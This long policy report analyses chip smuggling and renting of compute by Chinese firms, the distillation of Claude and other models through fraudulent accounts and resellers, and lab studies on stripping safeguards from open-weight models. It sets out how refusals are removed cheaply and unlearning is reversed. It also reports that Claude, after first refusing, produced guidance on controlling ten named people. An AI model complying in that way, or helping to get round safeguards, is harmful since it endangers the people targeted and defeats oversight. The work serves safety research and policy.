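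The Taiwanese case shows how much a unilateral rule can depend on other countries' laws. Taiwan plans to adopt the American controls but has not yet, so its prosecutors used charges such as forgery and breach of trust. They accuse nine people, including an Nvidia manager, of smuggling 74 servers to China and trying to send 56 more, which Taiwan's coast guard seized. Nvidia disputes the charges against its employee, saying it investigated thoroughly and found no sign that he knew about the alleged scheme, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

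The US government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These cases show that smugglers cannot count on staying anonymous, but identifying them can take years. The alleged Super Micro conspiracy began around October 2023, about two and a half years before the charges. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

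Chips still reach China partly because of money. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS recommended a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.

### Nvidia's view of enforcement

In 2025 Nvidia was still claiming that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

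Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly diverted chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him blaming a supply chain in which the smuggler may be "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness rather than a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

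Nvidia also argues that smuggled chips are a bad purchase. After Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition", and a spokesman says the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The argument is fair for large data centres, where chips regularly fail and engineers need the manufacturer's help. But buyers evidently expect the chips to work, since resale prices could be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charged, according to Epoch AI.

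Nvidia profits from selling more chips, so it has a reason to play down evasion and oppose strict controls. It has also begun to do more to prevent diversion. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* describes a new chief compliance officer and a technology for detecting diverted chips. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would add controls.

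### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it or bringing it to China. Before November 2026, it would have needed a US licence to buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could generally rent the same chips from a Malaysian company. BIS says its earlier rules already restricted some of these rentals, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), but most were a lawful way to avoid the licence requirement.

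ChinaTalk's count suggests that renting supplied more computing power than any other source:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million. A colleague at ChinaTalk reached nearly the same figure by a different method, estimating how much computing power China's AI models would need. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten. The estimate for renting is the least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Cloud companies would not say how much of their capacity Chinese customers use.

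The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives a lower estimate. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the institute expects renting to supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure matches the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

The different totals also explain part of the gap between estimates of the smuggled share. Epoch AI's estimate of "about a third" leaves out rented chips. Leaving them out of ChinaTalk's count too raises its smuggled share from 16% to 25%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling.

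Renting chips abroad may be less convenient for Chinese companies than using chips in China. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Malaysia was checking claims that Chinese engineers had travelled there to build AI models in local data centres. Tom's Hardware noted that this was more complicated than training in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because sending data that far causes delays. This is a weak reason, because a whole training run can take place inside one foreign data centre, and only the data and the finished model have to be sent.

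The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group and includes computing power that reaches the customer through an intermediary, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

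A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so Chinese companies may keep access. Smaller rentals remain lawful. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also relies on data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and if a data centre will not give a supplier this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about any prohibited use. It is too early to know how well this will work.

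### How much the controls achieved

Despite this evasion, China has far less computing power than the United States. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 5% excludes smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling would raise it to about 8%, and adding ChinaTalk's estimate of renting would raise it to about 13%. Google alone had about 25%.

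Smuggling and renting may have more than doubled the computing power available to Chinese companies while still leaving them far behind. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap of millions of chips.

It is harder to estimate how much of the gap the controls caused, because American companies would have spent more on data centres in any case. The leakage rate depends on how many more chips China would have bought lawfully without the controls, which nobody has observed. If the number is 4 million H100-equivalents, smuggling replaced about 17% of the lost purchases, and smuggling and renting together replaced about 42%. If it is 2 million, the figures are 33% and 84%. Some of the renting would have happened anyway, so the combined figures overstate the leakage, but in the 2 million case the controls might still have achieved little before the November rule.

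The high price of smuggled chips suggests that the controls made computing power more expensive for some buyers. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. High resale prices may therefore reflect a shortage of the newest chips more than a general shortage of computing power.

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has argued that the US would benefit from selling more chips to China. One reason to agree is that restrictions encourage Chinese customers to buy from Chinese suppliers. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia once had about 90% of China's AI chip market, and that Huang said in May 2025 that this had fallen to 50%. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the official speed of its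 chips.

But Huawei cannot make nearly enough of them. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Controls on chipmaking equipment are an important cause of Huawei's low output. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the advanced chips from its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, actually work, compared with about 90% at the Taiwanese company TSMC. People evaded these controls too. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made over 2 million of the main components for Huawei's AI chips after the restrictions began, for customers secretly acting for Huawei.

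The United States could not have restricted chipmaking equipment so effectively alone. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, and the Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own restrictions. China can rent Nvidia chips in any country that allows it, but it cannot easily replace ASML as a supplier. The equipment restrictions have been the hardest part of the policy to evade, and they also have the most support from other governments.

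Chinese developers have less computing power, but their best models are not far behind, as GLM-5.3 showed, though distillation may have helped some of them catch up. A shortage of chips probably does more to limit how many people a company can serve and how many large experiments it can run. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although a lack of chips is only one possible reason.

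## Provider and agency records: banned customers, copied models and misuse

A developer short of chips can save some of the computing its own research would need by training on a stronger model's outputs. American developers' terms forbid competitors from doing this without permission. Anthropic also does not sell its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security.

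Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, broke both rules. It attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and a reply) to the three companies and says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model can log the account, payment method, network address and time of every request, and usually the text, whereas nobody has a complete record of smuggled chips. Anthropic says it used such information to trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

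The records have gaps. Some services do not keep the text of customers' requests, and a request that comes through a reseller may reveal little about the person who wrote it. Harmful use can also look innocent when each conversation is read on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on the previous eight months, describes a group of dating apps on which Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks while posing as real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because nothing in it revealed that the apps were deceiving their users and charging them for it.

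A provider can count only the misuse it detects, so a rising count may mean more misuse or better detection. Suppose customers break a rule 100 times a month. If the provider catches 20 cases in one month and 60 in the next, its count triples even though misuse has not increased.

The organisations that publish these counts also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls against China. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged AI companies to act against copying that could "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies". These interests don't make the accusations false, and Anthropic also publishes cases in which its own safeguards failed, which a company that only wanted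 to look good would have left out.

### The counts for seven companies

In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
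| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which company was most active. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors, so a provider could not count this copying by looking for SenseTime's own accounts.

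In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic had already attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 640,000 a day. The two periods overlap, so we cannot add the totals. But if the June figure was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily rate, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

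Not all of these exchanges were meant to train a new model on Claude's replies. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own AI research. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. It saved at least some of the replies for training. The totals are therefore a better measure of how much these companies used a service that was closed to them than of how much they copied.

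Moonshot's customers got around Anthropic's regional ban without knowing it. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, asked whether a person on surveillance video was behaving abnormally. Anthropic learned of this only because the request reached its servers, and it would have had no record if Moonshot had answered with its own model, Kimi.

### The joint US advisory and China's reply

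On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been copying from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The models included OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as well as Claude.

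The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the copied data. If they are right, DeepSeek depended more on expensive American models than its admirers believed.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, so the dates cannot be exact. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose outputs Moonshot could train on without evading a regional ban.

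China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). It also accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* Even if that is true, it may not be equivalent to what the Chinese firms are accused of. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company could train on their outputs without creating a false account or breaking a regional ban.

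The denial does not address the specific evidence, such as the requests that Anthropic traced to staff at named companies. But outsiders cannot check that evidence, because most of it is in private records.

### How much access do resellers provide?

Many of the banned customers reached American models through resellers. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and handled requests from unrelated customers as well as copying models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that Chinese companies relied on networks of unauthorised resellers. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

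Similar reports from three competing companies make it more likely that the problem is real, although all three would benefit from action against Chinese rivals. Their figures cover particular campaigns, so we cannot use them to estimate the size of the resale trade. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, an American group that wants to protect the country's lead, presents Anthropic's figures as allegations without independent verification. SCSP also points out that using a reseller does not prove that a customer is copying the model.

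Bao and colleagues' study of preprints provides evidence on regional bans that does not depend on OpenAI's records. They detected extra ChatGPT use in excluded countries, which suggests that many researchers get past such bans for ordinary work, but the study does not show whether those researchers paid resellers.

### What copying does to a safety rule

A regional ban is meant to keep a capability from certain users, and safeguards to stop everyone else from misusing it. Distillation can weaken both by passing the capability to a developer that has not agreed to either. A copied model does not have Anthropic's filters. It could learn to refuse dangerous requests if the collected replies included refusals, but a developer that wants useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals.

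Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The company says this is because the copy acquires general reasoning ability, which is useful for almost every task. If so, a provider cannot stop dangerous skills from spreading just by refusing dangerous questions.

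A copied model's safeguards also depend on what the copying developer does next. That developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters, and Z.ai did further safety work before it published GLM-5.3. Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" is therefore too general. It would be fairer to say that the original developer loses control over which safeguards the copy has.

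Z.ai's preparations for GLM-5.3 are an example of leakage from one developer to another. Anthropic says that Z.ai first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, the strongest Claude model on general sale, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then used another American company's leading model to solve security problems, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's employees chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The strict rule on Fable protected its cyber skills, but Z.ai could still get similar material elsewhere. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

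The three US agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data even from Fable to train Kimi K3.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, for two reasons. Much of the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends on copying American models, so it doesn't prove that the controls have failed, and large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips. The first argument could help explain why Chinese models are so close to the best American ones despite the shortage of computing power. The second is weaker, because copying greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model, according to NSA, CISA and FBI, so a company that copies can get more out of the chips it has. Export controls may limit how much it can copy, but they also give it a stronger reason to do so.

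### How much ability came from the copying?

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies collected large numbers of outputs from American models. Several providers and the US government report this, and Anthropic describes how it identified the companies. There is much less evidence of how much these outputs improved any particular model.

EconoTimes says the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances, and that test scores cannot separate these from the effects of copying. Using Epoch AI's capabilities index, it estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The gap therefore widened during a year in which, according to the American agencies, organised copying was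 under way throughout. Copying may still have helped, since the gap might have widened more without it.

A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the copied outputs. Only the accused companies could do this with their own data, and they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a large effect plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of Kimi's or GLM's ability came from Claude. The public evidence is too weak to support the agencies' "critical core" claim.

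### American developers and other people's work

Critics reply that American developers also trained their models on material they had no permission to use. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, and OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use because it transforms them and does not prevent the sale of the originals. It has also said it could not license enough text at any price.

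A Chinese developer could make much the same argument about Claude's outputs. Anthropic might answer that the Chinese companies used false accounts and built a direct competitor. Authors could reply that using pirated books is no more honest, and that a chatbot can compete with them too. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own conduct differed, but received no reply before publication.

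This is a good objection to the claim that the Chinese companies did something uniquely wrong, but it is less relevant to safety. If a copied model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the harm is the same whether or not the original developer paid for the books it trained on. The objection is still a reason to separate the complaint about copying from the complaint about safety, since a company can use the language of safety to protect its commercial position.

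The Chinese companies may also have wronged their own customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed users' conversations, including names, email addresses and company data, into Claude. The users probably did not know.

### Making copying harder

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. The measures mainly protect the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers, which is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic calls the evidence early. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the measures will withstand new techniques.

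If a 90% reduction in data cut exchanges by the same proportion, Alibaba's 151 million would fall to about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to three companies together in February. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million. The measures also don't affect data the companies have already collected, and they may send some distillers to other providers, as Fable's safeguards did with Z.ai.

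Anthropic's defences against copying also burden honest customers. Anthropic says that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, and some developers have had to change their software. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic has also turned away significant revenue from the networks behind the copying.

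The American agencies go further, advising providers to give suspected distillers altered answers or a less capable model without telling them, according to Help Net Security. This might spoil a copied model more effectively than an open refusal. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and not know why. The agencies at least want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes.

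### Criminals, spies and police forces

Other customers break a provider's rules by using the model for crime, espionage or repression. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says the practice has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical, so they cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is.

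Some of the attacks succeeded on a large scale. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied emails from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals connected with a collective called ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations linked to European politics and published a searchable database of people associated with a political movement.

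It is hard to know how much of this the attackers could have done without Claude. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI mainly did work that would once have required a team. This seems plausible, but nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. Several attackers also used other models or freely available attack software, so losing Claude would have hindered them less than losing all AI help.

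For a month, the activist relied entirely on access stolen from Anthropic's customers. Provider records normally link misuse of a hosted model to the user responsible, but here they linked it to the customers whose access had been stolen.

Governments used Claude to watch their own citizens and critics abroad. A Chinese city's cyber police used it for daily reports on politically sensitive incidents, and a local state security office used it to profile activists overseas. In one related case, Anthropic says, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, producing guidance on controlling ten named people. In another, it complied across many sessions.

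Anthropic found these operations in several ways. An automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous, which led investigators to a service with dozens of scientific customers. Investigative journalists and researchers tipped the company off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found other cases by searching for weapons work. Which cases it found therefore depended partly on where it and its partners chose to look.

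### What cutting off access achieved

Bans were most useful against operations that needed the model every day. For example, a French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic removed the account before the network built a genuine audience. Bans also gave Anthropic a reason to share its findings with other AI companies and the authorities, who could act against the same people elsewhere.

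A ban achieves much less when the customer has already used the model to build something that works without it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to develop a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local computers with a local AI model, so closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with development but left the system running. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that did not need Claude by the time Anthropic banned its accounts. Bans are limited against distillation for the same reason, because a company keeps the data it collected before the ban.

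Banned customers can also come back. The service for scientists was in a region where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Anthropic closed the service's accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the service so that more permissive models handled the biology requests Claude would refuse, and the virus research continued. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group.

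Limits on the strongest models appear to have held up better than bans on particular customers. In the cases it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models apart from one distillation case. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to get the model failed.

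The limits also reduced the quality of help some people received. A researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that these two models provided mainly clerical help. But another customer took about an hour to write an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox using the much stronger Opus 5. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

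These scientists evaded a regional ban, but Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. Their work might lead to better vaccines as well as more dangerous viruses. A provider that blocked all such research would prevent some misuse but also hold back medicine, and some of the researchers would use another company's model.

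## Laboratory tests: how well safeguards hold once others have the model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were soon downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have stopped anyone from using the old one.

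A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor and ban users the way Anthropic did with some of its customers, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters. Products that other businesses build on the model also have its flaws, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot make those businesses install a fix.

The safeguards that remain are those inside the model, mainly its training to refuse dangerous requests. Laboratory tests can show how much work it takes to remove them and what the model can do afterwards, but not how many people remove them or how much harm follows. Expert testers, including official institutes, can still get past hosted models' safeguards, but developers have made this much harder, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

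### What it costs to remove a model's refusals

In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat with less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite this and several similar results from the same period, along with evidence that fine-tuning a model for an ordinary purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals. A company could then unknowingly offer the weakened model to its own customers.

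The 2023 result showed that removing safeguards was cheap, but not how dangerous the modified model was. A model that complies with every request is not much help if it contains little relevant knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured both compliance and knowledge. It tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in ten sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

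To measure willingness, they put 1,111 requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to each model, and used another AI model to judge whether it had complied. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is the difference between a model's score before and after someone removes its safeguards.

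On biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although one 70-billion-parameter version complied more often. After the safeguards were removed, models complied with up to 95%. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Safety training had taught the models to refuse dangerous requests but had not erased the knowledge needed to answer them.

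The table shows how the measure works if both models go from complying with 5% of requests to 95%. These compliance rates are illustrative, but the accuracy figures are roughly those Dombrowski and colleagues found.

| | Smallest Llama | Largest Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Score before removal | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Score after removal | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

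Before removal, the two models look almost equally safe, so a regulator who tested only the released versions would miss most of the difference between them. The Qwen models show the same pattern, and the gap is wider in larger models.

The measure probably overstates small models' abilities. Each question had four answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing. If it also complied with every request, it would score 0.25 for dangerous capability without having any. Correcting for guesses would lower the smallest Llama's accuracy from 55% to 40%, but the largest one's only from 85% to 80%. The gap would then widen even more with size.

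A more serious problem is that the knowledge questions were harmless. A model may be worse at helping with an actual weapon than at answering textbook questions, in which case the scores are too high. Dombrowski and colleagues used this indirect measure because they knew of no suitable set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model. Some modified models' answers to harmless trivia questions were rated 10 to 30 percentage points lower, although larger models lost less. But another method caused almost no loss, so developers cannot count on this damage to deter people.

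Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families, whose developers had not trained them to resist modification. Newer models could have stronger protection.

### Making models harder to modify

According to Casper and colleagues, anyone with enough training data can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model. A developer can still try to make this take so much work that fewer people succeed.

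One approach is unlearning, which means training a finished model further to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject. This should work better than training it to refuse, because getting past a refusal doesn't help if the knowledge is gone, but the knowledge often comes back. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

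Researchers who invent such defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test these defences, even the best hold for only several hundred training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. Examples and steps are different units, so we cannot calculate how far the two sets of results disagree. But inventors tend to test a defence against the kinds of attack they designed it for, and a defence that stops one kind can fail against another. The defences that last longest also tend to reduce the model's fluency and general knowledge.

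Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, has done better. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. The result comes mainly from a 2025 study of biological threats led by O'Brien, who is also an author of the review by Casper and colleagues. Filtering in that study took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Other teams have also used filtering to reduce models' knowledge of biological threats.

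A tenfold improvement may not be enough if removal was already very cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The lack of suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Removing a model's refusals gives access to knowledge it already has, but a filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so the attacker has to supply it. That requirement could stop a novice, but an expert would find it easier to meet. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this is.

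Filtering also has several known weaknesses:

- It seems to work best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, or for simple behaviour such as writing abusive text.
- The results depend on how a developer does it. OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss.
- A model that never learned a subject can still answer questions about it if someone gives it a document that contains the answers.
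- In some fields the harmful and useful knowledge are nearly the same. A model needs to understand how attackers break into computers if it is to help defend them.

Filtering is hard for one developer to adopt alone when the material also has legitimate uses. A developer that removed all material on hacking would have a worse product for security teams. Those teams could switch to a competitor's model, and so could attackers. Filtering is easier to adopt for material with little legitimate use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues suggest that developers share filters for material such as weapon-making instructions and images of child abuse, since no company benefits from training on it.

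### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also let a small group use a model first, then gradually widen access before deciding whether to publish the weights. Meanwhile, it can watch for misuse, fix problems and change its plans. Bengio and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release. If the auditors find a serious danger, the developer can still keep the weights private, which is impossible once they are published.

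Staged release does not make the published weights harder to modify. Its value depends on whether early users find the important problems and the developer is willing to act on them. A developer racing others might shorten or skip the early stages.

Casper and colleagues discuss some technical ways to give people part of a model's benefits before a full release. A developer could release part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers, but the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and a determined user might be able to reconstruct the missing part. It could publish an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the largest Llama that Dombrowski and colleagues tested has 405 billion. It could also make a model run only on particular secure hardware, which many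 smaller organisations could not afford.

None of these methods would help trace a model after a full release. Developers can instead put a hidden mark in the weights, so that an investigator can recognise the model even if someone has renamed it. But Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing a model, can make current marks undetectable. Even a mark that survived these changes would not identify the person using the model.

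### What developers say they do

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten open-weight language models released in 2025, choosing the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and Z.ai. Six of the ten reports mention choosing or filtering training data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer. None mentions training a model to resist modification, releasing it in stages, or marking it so that others can trace it. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after being deliberately modified for harm.

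A developer may take precautions without reporting them, and Casper and colleagues did not judge how well the methods worked. Several companies also published separate filters for others to use with their models. Z.ai mentioned none of the five practices in its report on GLM-4.5, but that does not show what safety work it did on GLM-5.3 a year later.

Dombrowski and colleagues found similar gaps. Meta said it had assessed whether its Llama models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but did not publish the methods or results. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

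Testing only the released version makes sense for a hosted model, because customers use that version. For an open-weight model, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that developers assess what a well-funded group could do with the model after modifying it. If a developer tests only the model as released, the framework would set a lower limit on dangerous ability than for a hosted model, so an open-weight model could count as too dangerous to release even if a hosted model with the same test score did not.

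OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the best available example of such an assessment. The company modified the model to be as dangerous as possible and reported that it still fell short of the level OpenAI calls "high" capability. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored similarly.

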